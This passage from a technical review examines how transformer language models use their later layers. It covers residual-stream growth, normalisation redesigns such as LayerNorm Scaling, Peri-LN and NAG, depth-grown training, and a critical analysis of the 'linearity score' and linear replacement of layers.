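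To work out how fast this happens, Sun, Song and colleagues assume that the streams and the weights are normally distributed and independent, with mean zero. They conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. They also derive an upper limit on how strongly the final output can respond to the input of the first layer:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1} \right\rVert \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left( 1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2} \right)$$

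$A$ and $B$ are constants for the whole network. If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number, no matter how many layers the network has. Extra layers then barely change how the output depends on the input.

The weak point is the assumption that $A$ and $B$ are the same at every depth, so later layers do not have larger weights. If layer outputs had a fixed length, the stream's length would grow at most linearly, even if all updates pointed in the same direction. Exponential growth requires later layers to write longer vectors, as they do in GPT2-XL, but larger weights or gains also increase $J_f$, which can offset the division by $\sigma$. One therefore has to measure how close late layers come to the identity in trained models.

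Sun, Song and colleagues computed the Jacobians of LLaMA2-7B, averaged over tokens. In deeper layers, the off-diagonal entries were nearly zero, which fits their argument. But averaging over tokens can hide part of a layer's effect, because responses with opposite signs cancel.

They also removed single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested the shortened models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Removing a late layer usually made little difference. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, the late layers mattered most. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so they also trained two models with 130 million weights that differed only in where they put the normalisation. Removing almost any layer after the first did little harm to the pre-norm model, whereas in the post-norm model it was the early layers that could be removed with little harm. This is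 good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects which layers a model relies on, but it does not show that update size is the reason.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, in otherwise identical pre-norm models. In the deeper models, the variance at the last layer was higher, individual layers had less effect, and swapping layers did less damage. Because the variance and the layers' effect both changed with depth, the experiment does not show whether one causes the other. Redesigns that alter the size of the updates test this more directly.

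### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun, Song and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. This is meant to slow the growth of the residual stream, so that later layers have a shorter vector to change.

At initialisation, however, it makes late updates smaller, even relative to the stream. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the output of layer 81 has length 1/9. The stream is shorter too, with a squared length of $1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{80}$, or about 6, instead of 81. The relative update size is therefore about 0.045, less than half the 0.11 of an ordinary pre-norm model. The change does not restrict what the model can learn, because multiplying the gains of layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$ would undo it exactly. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds.

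In the original experiments, the change lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 in a model with 130 million weights and from 17.02 to 15.71 in one with a billion. In a model with 7 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50. In the smallest model, the output variance of the last layer reached about 25 instead of 175. Later layers also seemed to do more, since removing them reduced accuracy more than in the pre-norm model, and the streams at neighbouring layers were less similar.

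LayerNorm Scaling has a smaller advantage over models that use scaled initialisation, which starts the output weights of each sublayer at smaller values. In a model with 250 million weights, scaled initialisation alone lowered perplexity from 21.92 to 20.98, LayerNorm Scaling alone to 20.35, and both together to 20.79. Sun, Song and colleagues therefore advise against combining them.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, could not confirm that LayerNorm Scaling makes later layers do more. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights and computed a depth score for each. This score is the average layer number, weighted by how much skipping a layer for earlier tokens changes the predictions at later tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the score at both sizes, which means the models relied more on their early layers. Two other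 tests gave the same result. Predictions read from the residual stream resembled the final ones at an earlier layer, and accuracy on a reasoning task levelled off sooner. LayerNorm Scaling improved the loss slightly in the smaller model, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not in the larger one, where the loss was 1.97 with it and 1.96 without it.

Kapl and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm Scaling may lose its effect in larger models. But size cannot be the whole explanation, since the original experiments found a gain at 7 billion weights, and the depth score moved in the wrong direction even at 360 million. The amount of training differs much more than size does. The 7-billion-weight model had seen about three tokens per weight, and the 1.7-billion-weight model about 235.

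The results at similar sizes are consistent with this. Sun, Song and colleagues found an improvement in perplexity from 19.58 to 18.20 with 350 million weights and 6 billion training tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a fall in loss of 0.07. Kapl and colleagues found a difference in loss of only 0.02 with 360 million weights and 200 billion tokens. The advantage may shrink as training goes on, although the two teams also used different data and different tests of depth.

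*DEPTHBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the sceptical result. It compares ten designs with about 400 million weights, each trained with a tuned learning rate. The best rate for LayerNorm Scaling was five times that of ordinary pre-norm. Even so, the LayerNorm Scaling model gained little from extra layers, and skipping one of its later layers seldom strongly affected the layers after it.

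### Normalising the output as well

Peri-LN normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{Norm}(f(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)))$$

Gemma 3 uses the same design, which some papers call Sandwich-LN. The output normalisation fixes the length of the vector each layer adds, up to its learned gains. As a result, in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the variance of the stream stayed much smaller than with pre-norm and did not explode during training.

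This does not by itself make late updates large. If every output has the same length and the outputs are orthogonal, the relative update size is again $1/\sqrt{l}$, now throughout training. Later layers can make larger updates than this only by learning larger gains. Kim and colleagues found that the gains varied with depth, and that models with learnable gains had a slightly lower loss than models with gains fixed at 1.

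They trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens, with five random seeds each. Peri-LN lowered the loss from 3.43 to 3.34 at 400 million weights, from 3.29 to 3.18 at 1.5 billion and from 3.20 to 3.11 at 3.2 billion. After training, the streams at different layers were also less alike than with pre-norm. But the pre-norm runs had many sudden jumps in the gradient, and some diverged. Peri-LN had far fewer jumps, and its benchmark scores varied less than half as much between seeds. Its lower loss may therefore come from smoother training rather than from later layers doing more. Wang and colleagues found that Peri-LN, like LayerNorm Scaling, gained little from extra layers and that its late layers had few strong effects on one another.

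### Making updates independent of the stream's length

A more direct test is to make the relative update size independent of how long the stream has become. Figliolia and Millidge do this in a design they call NAG, for norm-agnostic. It stores the direction of the stream, a vector $u$ of length 1, separately from its length. From each layer's output it removes the part parallel to $u$ and scales the rest to length 1, which gives a vector $v$. The new direction is that of

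$$u + \alpha_l \, m_l(u) \, v$$

Here $\alpha_l$ is a learned number that sets the layer's maximum update size, and $m_l(u)$ is a learned function with values between 0 and 1 that can reduce the update for particular tokens. Since $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal, the layer turns the stream by $\arctan(\alpha_l m_l(u))$, whatever the stream's length.

A simpler version, which only multiplied each output by the current length of the stream, was very unstable. Early in training, a layer's output often points in nearly the same direction as its input, so each layer mostly made the stream longer, and these increases compounded. Removing the part of each output that is parallel to the stream prevents this.

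Figliolia and Millidge compared NAG with ordinary models at five depths from 18 to 40 layers. The deeper models were narrower, which kept every model at about 900 million weights, with 150 million used for each token. After 50 billion tokens, NAG had the lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage was largest in the deepest models. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, it raised accuracy from 50.8 to 51.7 percent with 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 percent with 40. Results on other benchmarks were mixed.

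With NAG, later layers also changed the stream more than in the ordinary models. The average relative update size was nearly the same at all depths. The total turning grew about linearly with the number of layers, whereas in the ordinary models it grew more slowly, as the rule for random weights would predict. This is the clearest case of larger late updates occurring with a lower loss. It does not prove that the larger updates lowered the loss, because NAG also lets each layer adjust its update to the token, which the ordinary models cannot do.

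Figliolia and Millidge tried several ways of making the starting values of $\alpha_l$ fall with depth, and $1/\sqrt{l}$ worked best. So even in a design built to give all layers equal influence, it helped to start with the same small late updates as in a pre-norm model, which training then evened out.

### Several streams, or a choice of earlier outputs

Other designs don't limit a layer to reading the plain sum of all earlier outputs. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams, four in the experiments described here. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams and writes its output back to each with a different weight. Attention residuals replace the running sum by giving each sublayer a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, with weights that the model computes for each token. A late layer can then read an early result without everything the model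 has written since.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such models make better use of depth. They kept each model at about 400 million weights by making the deeper ones narrower, so extra layers could improve a model only if they helped more than the width they replaced. They trained each model on about 8 billion tokens and examined the last three quarters of the layers in the 32-layer versions.

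| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Pairs where skipping one layer strongly changes the later layer's update | Pairs where swapping the layers strongly changes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Two layers depend "strongly" on each other if skipping the earlier one changes the later one's update by more than 45 percent of its length, or if swapping them changes the loss by more than 15 percent. By both measures, the late layers of the two newer designs depend more on one another than those of the pre-norm model. Adding layers improved the loss only in the newer designs, where it kept improving up to 70 layers.

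The results were less clear when Wang and colleagues removed single layers and measured accuracy on school science questions. The model with hyper-connections behaved much like the pre-norm one. Both depended heavily on the first layer, but removing any single later layer usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The model with attention residuals was sensitive to the removal of a wider range of layers, including the last. A layer can therefore strongly affect later layers without being necessary for a particular task.

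The benefit also depends on the details of the design. One form of attention residuals uses less memory by storing sums over blocks of layers instead of every layer's output. With this form, the first eight layers of the 32-layer model mostly read the embedding rather than building on one another, and performance was best with 20 layers. A more stable form of hyper-connections restricts how the streams can mix. Its four streams became nearly parallel, and extra depth gave no consistent gain. At 1.6 billion weights, the full version of attention residuals still improved with depth, while hyper-connections no longer showed a clear trend.

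Adding layers also makes the model slower. Going from 16 to 70 layers with the same number of weights raised the computation needed to process a 4,096-token text from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations, and running time rose more steeply.

### Models with hundreds of layers

The differences between designs grow in very deep models. Srivastava and Kanan trained models with up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each method and depth. Ordinary pre-norm improved up to 256 layers but got worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-LN, which were meant to improve on pre-norm, already got worse beyond 96 layers.

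Srivastava and Kanan's LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth. They describe it as widening the residual stream, unlike methods that damp it. Among the other methods, only DeepNet improved at every depth, and its loss remained well above LayerRoPE's. DeepNet is a post-norm design that multiplies the stream by a constant before adding each sublayer's output. These results show that additional layers can still be useful at depths where pre-norm fails, but we can't tell from a loss curve whether the last layers or the earlier ones are responsible for the improvement.

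### The same architecture with different training

Later layers can also become more important without any change to the architecture. Kapl and colleagues grew ordinary pre-norm models during training, starting with four layers and repeatedly inserting four more in the middle, copied from existing layers. The copies and originals diverged as training continued. Training took only about 77 percent of the usual computation because the early stages used shallow models.

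One study grew models by copying layers, and compared two ways of choosing those layers against normal training. At 1.7 billion weights and 24 layers, both kinds of grown model had higher depth scores than the normally trained one. On a task that requires keeping track of the values of variables, the normal model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. In the middle of the grown models, the relative size of the attention updates rose within each group of four layers and fell back at the start of the next. At 360 million weights, the differences in depth use were less consistent.

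The finished models use the same pre-norm equations as the normally trained one, so the architecture does not force later layers to contribute as little as they usually do. Part of the effect must come from how models are trained.

Using the later layers more did not improve prediction in general. The better of the two growing methods gave a loss of 1.96, the same as normal training. However, the grown model did better on reasoning tasks. It solved 18.6 percent of simple maths word problems, against 13.8 percent for the normal model, and scored 47 percent against 35 percent on a set of copying and variable-tracking tasks. After additional training on mathematical text, its lead shrank to about one percentage point on the word problems but was still ten points on the copying and variable-tracking tasks.

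## What does it show that a linear map can imitate a whole layer?

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other language models, a single matrix can turn the residual stream at one layer into the stream at the next with very little error. The linearity score, which measures this fit from 0 to 1, was about 0.99. But the skip connection already copies the old stream into the new one, so a matrix that just copies its input is nearly right whenever the update is small. A layer whose update is a tenth as long as the stream would score 0.99 even if the update had no linear relation to the stream.

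### How the linearity score works

To compute the score for one layer, run text through the model and record every token's stream before and after the layer. Put the streams before the layer into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the streams after it into the rows of $Y$. Then:

1. Subtract the average row from each matrix, which leaves only the differences between tokens.
2. Divide each matrix by its overall length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Call the results $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$.
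3. Find the matrix $A$ that brings $\tilde X A$ as close as possible to $\tilde Y$ in squared error.
4. Subtract the remaining squared error from one.

$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2$$

This is the R² of the best linear prediction of the next stream, computed on the same tokens that determined $A$.

Suppose the stream is a single number and the text has three tokens, with values 3, 5 and 7 before the layer and 4, 4 and 10 after it. Subtracting the mean from each set gives −2, 0 and 2 before the layer and −2, −2 and 4 after it. The best multiplier is 1.5, which predicts −3, 0 and 3. The squared errors add up to 6 and the squared targets to 24, so the score is 1 − 6/24, or 0.75.

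Unlike the cosine similarity of neighbouring streams, the score ignores the part that all tokens share. But besides being linear, the matrix $A$ acts on each token separately, so it can predict information that attention brings in from earlier tokens only as far as the current token's stream already contains it.

In every model that Razzhigaev and colleagues tested, the layers had linearity scores close to 1. When they subtracted the stream before each layer from the stream after it and measured the linearity of the difference, the scores dropped considerably. They conceded that the small norm of the layers' outputs partly explains the high scores, and that the linearity is less straightforward than it first appears.

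### Why small updates are enough

Let $F = Y - X$ be the centred updates, and let $r$ be their length relative to $X$. Suppose that no linear map can predict anything about $F$ from $X$. The best that $A$ can do is to copy the stream, and the whole update remains as error. Since $F$ and $X$ are uncorrelated, their squared lengths add up, which gives

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the score is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99. With $r = 0.2$, it is 1 − 0.04/1.04, or about 0.96. The last column of the table shows the score if a linear map can predict half of the update's variance, assuming the update is still orthogonal to the stream on average.

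| Relative update size | Score if the update is unpredictable | Score if half its variance is predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 0.959 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

The score therefore depends much more on the size of the update than on what kind of function the layer computes. There is an exact relation between the two. Adding the identity matrix to a matrix that predicts the update gives a matrix that predicts the next stream, with the same error. The two fits differ only in the variance by which one divides that error:

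$$1 - \text{score} = \left(1 - R^2_{\text{update}}\right) \frac{\lVert F \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

In the three-token example, the updates are 1, −1 and 3. After centring they are 0, −2 and 2, and their squares add up to 8. The best linear fit to them again leaves a squared error of 6. This error gives a score of 0.75 when compared with 24, but an R² of only 0.25 when compared with 8.

Any claim that a layer is nearly linear therefore needs a baseline, the identity map, which predicts that the layer changes nothing. In the example, the identity map leaves an error of 8 and scores 1 − 8/24, or 0.67. The best linear map closes a quarter of the gap between 0.67 and 1, and this fraction is the R² of the update. Reporting the identity map's score next to the linearity score therefore lets readers calculate how linear the update is.

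Earlier measurements give a rough baseline for real models. Liu and colleagues found a neighbour cosine of 0.99 in OPT-175B, which corresponds to a score of about 0.98 if the updates are unpredictable. The same calculation with Gahtan and colleagues' average update sizes gives 0.97 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.86 for Llama-3.1-8B. These conversions are imprecise because the three measures weight tokens differently. Still, small updates alone would not produce a score of 0.99 in a model with updates as large as Llama's. A score that high would mean that either a linear map can predict much of the update or a few very large values dominate the score.

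### A few tokens or dimensions can dominate the score

The score sums squared errors over all tokens and dimensions, so the tokens and dimensions with the largest variance count most. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, massive activations make the first token's stream 310 times as long as the others. Its squared length is about 96,000 times that of a typical token, while the other 511 tokens in a 512-token text add up to only 511 times that of a typical token. A map that reproduced the first token's stream and predicted nothing about the rest would score about 0.995. The middle layers hardly change this stream, so it is easy to reproduce.

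A similar imbalance exists between dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in models such as BERT and GPT-2, although these were not the dimensions that mattered most for the model's behaviour. Standardising each dimension corrected for this. Standardising the outputs would also help with the linearity score, but standardising the inputs would not, because $A$ can already undo any rescaling of them.

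Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, found an extreme case in the MLP of GPT-2's third layer. The best linear map accounted for 99.6 percent of the MLP's output variance, but only 16 percent of the variance in the median output dimension. Nearly all the output variance was in a single direction.

The variance that a map misses can also be the part the model needs. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 2 of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream held 90 percent of the variance after an early layer. Salfati then kept only the directions with the most variance in several middle layers and measured perplexity:

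| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

The table shows that a stream can be 99 percent correct by variance and still be a poor basis for predicting the next token. It does not show how much a 1 percent error at one layer would worsen predictions, because the damage builds up over several layers.

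### What many nearly linear layers add up to

Applying several matrices in sequence is equivalent to applying a single matrix. If every layer were a linear map of each token's stream, the layers together would equal one matrix applied to the embedding, and the model could not use earlier tokens, just as a model with no layers cannot. All the information a language model uses from earlier text therefore comes through the part of the layers' updates that these maps don't capture.

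The part of the stream that a linear map can't predict can become large over many layers. Suppose each of 80 layers adds an update of relative size 0.1 that no linear map can predict from the streams before it. A linear map would score 0.99 on each layer, but the best linear map from the first stream to the last would account for $1/1.01^{80}$, or 45 percent, of the variance. With updates of relative size 0.2, the score on each layer would still be 0.96, but the map across all 80 layers would account for 4 percent.

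Razzhigaev and colleagues also note that a combination of nearly linear layers can produce a non-linear result. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear fit was much worse for a few tokens than for most. They suggest that rare features trigger strongly non-linear processing at a few tokens, and that this processing greatly affects what the model does. That remains a hypothesis, but an average over all tokens could easily miss such an effect.

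### Removing layers or replacing them with a matrix

Removing a layer is the same as replacing it with the identity map. Experiments that compare removal with linear replacement therefore also use the identity as a baseline, but they measure the model's performance instead of how closely the map fits the layer's output. Before the linearity score existed, *Rewiring the Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTMs* (2020) proposed replacing one layer of a trained model with a linear map and measuring how much performance drops. It also warned that skip connections make the identity easy to learn, which might limit how non-linear the layers become.

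Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the layers with the highest linearity scores, one after another. Removing a few did little harm. Perplexity rose less when they replaced the layers with linear maps trained to imitate the layers' outputs. This advantage combines the effects of the linear maps and the additional training.

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, made the comparison without additional training. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fitted one matrix to replace them. The matrix acts on the MLP output of the last layer before the gap, so the skip connection carries the rest of the stream unchanged. With the identity map, the model kept 82.5 percent of its original benchmark accuracy, but its perplexity on a word-prediction test rose from 3.1 to 2,217. With the fitted matrix, it kept about 90 percent of its accuracy, and perplexity was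 between 16 and 20, depending on the fitting method.

The missing layers thus had a very useful linear part that copying the stream did not supply. But perplexity was still at least five times the original, so the linear part alone was not enough to replace them.

*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) compares removing layers from Mistral-7B with replacing them with linear maps, for different numbers of layers. The original model averaged 70.2 percent on eight benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the drop in score from removing layers was avoided by replacing them instead.

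| Layers affected | Average after removal | Average after linear replacement | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 13% |
| 8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 23% |
| 12 | 37.3 | 49.4 | 37% |

The two methods choose layers by different criteria, so the comparison is not exact, but well over half of the loss remained in each case after linear replacement. Changing the attention sublayers did much less harm. The average was 69.4 percent with eight of them removed and 70.0 percent with eight replaced by linear maps.

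*SHIFT-LLM* (2026) builds the identity baseline into its method by keeping the skip connection and fitting a linear correction only to the missing update, using the full stream at that point as input.

Linear maps that each fit one layer well can still fail when they replace several layers together. Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map, which raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151, and the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. The skip connections carry the error from each replacement into the input of later layers, so a map that fits a later layer in the intact model may no longer fit.

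### How linearity changes during training

Some developers publish copies of their models saved at different stages of pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of text. Using such copies, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the linearity score fell gradually, on average, during pretraining. They then fine-tuned seven models, or trained them further for a specific task, on three language-understanding tasks and one that involved judging the quality of answers. Linearity rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by between 0.004 and 0.38.

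Linearity scores fall during pretraining and rise during fine-tuning, but the pretraining scores include the skip connection and the fine-tuning scores exclude it, so the two results don't show that fine-tuning reverses an effect of pretraining. A score that includes the skip connection falls whenever updates grow relative to the residual stream, even if the updates themselves stay just as linear. The fine-tuning result is therefore better evidence of a change in the layers' own functions.

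In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues pretrained small models with an extra penalty that pulled the streams at neighbouring layers towards the same direction:

$$L_{\text{cosine}} = \lambda \sum_l \left(1 - \cos(h_{l+1}, h_l)\right)$$

This made the layers less linear when measured without the skip connection. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model compensates for having less freedom to change the stream by processing it less linearly. The result is surprising, but an update can become smaller and less linear at the same time.

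The penalty also seemed to improve the models. The mean score on ten benchmarks, most of them from SuperGLUE, rose from 41.1 to 42.8 in a model with 150 million weights and from 43.3 to 46.1 in one with 650 million. GPT-4 gave higher marks to stories that the regularised models completed.

The evidence for a general improvement is modest. A third of the gain in the larger model came from one yes-or-no test, where accuracy rose from 48.5 to 57.5 percent, and two of the ten scores fell. The paper gives one result for each setting, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. We can't tell whether lower linearity caused the gain either, because the penalty also limits how far each layer turns the stream. If the gain is real, it is worth comparing with designs that try to improve models by enlarging late updates.

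### Later uses of the score

*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) examines why neighbouring layers have similar weights. It cites as a related finding that the relation between neighbouring streams is nearly linear, and less so without the skip connection. In a 16-layer network that classified handwritten digits, the main input directions of neighbouring weight matrices had an average cosine of 0.96 with skip connections and 0.36 without them. Skip connections help to align the weights by passing similar training signals to neighbouring layers. They were not sufficient on their own, because the cosine was only 0.26 when the network kept them but had no non-linear function. Skip connections can therefore make neighbouring layers' weights similar, as well as their streams, but similar weights do not make a layer linear.

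In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) adapted the score to individual tokens by measuring the length of the error that the linear map leaves at each one. They also trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's streams. Articles and punctuation marks stored the most context, and tokens that stored more context tended to have smaller linear errors. Across 13 models, the correlation ranged from 0.05 in Llama-3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma-2-9b. Update size could account for part of this correlation. The error is not divided by the length of the token's update, so a token that the layers barely change looks linear whatever the layers compute.

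In 2026, the score reached multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, applied it to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, both built on Mistral-7B, and reported almost perfect linearity for text and image tokens. They concluded that the layers are highly linear even without the skip connection. Their published formula for this second score does not support that conclusion:

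$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - (\tilde Y - \tilde X) \rVert^2$$

The term $\tilde X A + \tilde X$ equals $\tilde X (A + I)$. Since $A$ can be any matrix, so can $A + I$, so the formula always gives the same value as the ordinary linearity score. To measure the update itself, one would have to divide the squared error by the squared length of the difference $\tilde Y - \tilde X$.

The text scores also come from only 1,563 tokens, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of each stream. With so few tokens, a linear map can generally fit any outputs exactly, even random ones, so we learn nothing about the layer from a score near 1. The 21,964 image tokens are too many to fit random outputs exactly, but a map with 4,096 inputs would still account for about 19 percent of the variance of pure noise. Testing the map on tokens not used to fit it would remove this advantage.

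## How linear is the update itself, without the skip connection?

The update's linearity varies from layer to layer, even within one model. Whipp found that the best linear map accounts for 99.6 percent of the variance in the output of one GPT-2 MLP and for only 22 percent in another. A linearity score of about 0.99 can hide such differences, because it also counts how well the map copies the stream. Replacing a single sublayer with its linear map often reduces performance only slightly, but replacing several at once can reduce it far more than the separate results would suggest.

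### How the test works

Linear recoverability is the R² of the best linear map from a sublayer's input to its own output, measured on tokens that played no part in the fitting. The test of an MLP has four steps:

1. Run text through the model and record, at every token, the normalised vector $x$ that enters the MLP and the vector $y$ that it returns.
2. Find the matrix $W$ and the constant vector $b$ for which $Wx + b$ comes closest to $y$ in squared error.
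3. Compute R² on held-out tokens.
4. Put the map into the model in place of the MLP, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much perplexity rises.

Step 2 has an exact solution:

$$W = C_{yx} C_{xx}^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar y - W \bar x$$

$C_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which measures how each pair of input numbers varies together. $C_{yx}$ measures how each output number varies with each input number. Bars denote averages.

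Training $W$ step by step instead can make a nearly linear MLP look strongly non-linear. For the MLP in GPT-2's second layer, Whipp obtained an R² of only 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, while the exact solution reached 0.95. The inputs to this MLP vary about 30 million times as much in some directions as in others. In plain gradient descent, the directions with the most variance limit the step size, so the map learns the directions with little variance extremely slowly. Whipp needed about 50,000 steps to get close to the exact solution.

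The result also depends on the inputs. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero returns 1, 2 and 3 on the inputs 1, 2 and 3, so a linear map matches it exactly. On −1, 0 and 1 it returns 0, 0 and 1, and the best linear map has an R² of 0.75. Linear recoverability therefore depends on both the sublayer and the inputs it receives in its own model.

### The MLPs of three small models

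Whipp measured all 12 MLPs in each of three models with 768-dimensional streams. Layer numbers start at 0 here.

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
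| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and non-linear function, but their profiles are nearly opposite. In layer 1, the linear map raises GPT-2's perplexity by 1.1 and Pythia's by 63. Whipp concludes that recoverability is learned rather than set by the architecture.

The comparison shows that size and the choice of non-linear function don't determine recoverability. But the two architectures differ in other ways. For example, Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel, so its MLP can't use what attention adds in the same layer. A cleaner test would compare models of identical design trained from different random initial weights.

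The choice of text matters much less. Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and the profiles correlated at 0.95 or higher with those from Wikipedia text. *TOAST* (2024) reports something similar for image transformers, where the easiest and hardest layers to replace stayed the same across datasets.

Two MLPs can have similar R² even though only one of them is linear in most of its output. The R² is 0.95 for the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 and 0.92 for the one in layer 0 of Pythia, but the R² of the median output dimension is 0.26 in the GPT-2 layer and 0.89 in the Pythia layer. A linear map that uses a single direction reaches 90 percent of the full R² in the GPT-2 layer, while reaching the same share in the Pythia layer takes 376 directions.

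Whipp also tested whether the non-linear remainder consists of products of two features. Adding 16 such products to the linear map improved R² by less than 0.01 in the median MLP and by at most 0.13. The gain did not correlate with how non-linear the MLP was. The result is notable for llama-160m, whose MLPs explicitly multiply two projections of their input.

In a check on two MLPs of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, a linear map reached an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07. The median output dimension had a negative R², meaning the map predicted it worse than its average would. This suggests that overfitting is part of the problem. The map had 2,048 input dimensions and was fitted on 12,000 tokens, the low end of Whipp's range. Under those conditions, a map that could reach 0.2 with unlimited data would score only about 0.04 on held-out tokens. These MLPs are probably far from linear, but perhaps not as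 far as the figures suggest.

### Whole layers, and two conflicting figures for GPT-2

Salfati applied a similar test to the update of a whole layer, including attention. In Mistral 7B, R² rose from 0.17 at the first layer to 0.45 at layer 5, 0.58 at layer 15, 0.64 at layer 25 and 0.93 at the last layer. Salfati interprets this as early layers building features non-linearly and late layers refining them almost linearly.

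Part of the rise could come from the method. Salfati had only two tokens for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions and limited overfitting with ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix. The matrix needs larger entries to produce an output of a given length from a shorter input, and the stream's vectors are shortest in the first layers. If the penalty was the same at every depth, it restricted the matrices for the early layers most.

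For GPT-2, Salfati reports an R² of about 0.95 at all depths, whereas Whipp found 0.2 to 0.4 for the MLPs in the middle layers. Their methods differ in several ways that could explain the gap, but neither author applied both methods to the same data, so any explanation is an inference.

Salfati predicted the combined output of attention and the MLP from the residual stream before normalisation. If GPT-2's attention outputs have large norms and are easy to predict, they raise the R² of the whole layer even when the MLP is strongly non-linear.

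The two also define R² differently. Whipp compares the error with the variance around the average output, and Salfati compares it with the full squared length of the update. Salfati's version therefore rewards a map for reproducing whatever all updates have in common. If $v$ is the share of the squared length that remains after subtracting the average update, then

$$R^2_{\text{uncentred}} = 1 - v\,(1 - R^2_{\text{centred}})$$

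This difference alone could turn 0.3 into 0.95 only if the average update held 93 percent of the squared length. That is a large share, but GPT-2's variance is unusually concentrated, so a shared component and a few very large dimensions could together have a strong effect.

Salfati also fitted only the directions that hold 95 percent of the update's variance. The map can't predict anything outside them, so R² has a ceiling of about 0.95, which is where the GPT-2 figures lie. Salfati computed R² on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit the map. With that many tokens, a linear map in a 768-dimensional model would account for about 9 percent of the variance in pure noise.

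The GPT-2 figure is best read as a rough overall value, because Salfati's table lists it for layers 15, 25 and 31, but GPT-2 has only 12 layers. Whipp's held-out measurements are better evidence of what the middle MLPs compute.

### The cost of one replacement

In an early test, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced one layer at a time with a linear map (*Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTM*, an earlier version of *Rewiring the Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTMs*). In a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers, most replacements lowered the BLEU score by less than 2 percent, and replacing either of two decoder layers raised it slightly. A second model used an LSTM, a network with learned gates that control what it keeps and what it adds, in place of the skip connections. All twelve replacements were more harmful in that model, and replacing the last decoder layer lowered the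 score by 30 percent instead of 4 percent. This fits the idea that a model with skip connections relies less on the non-linearity of any one layer.

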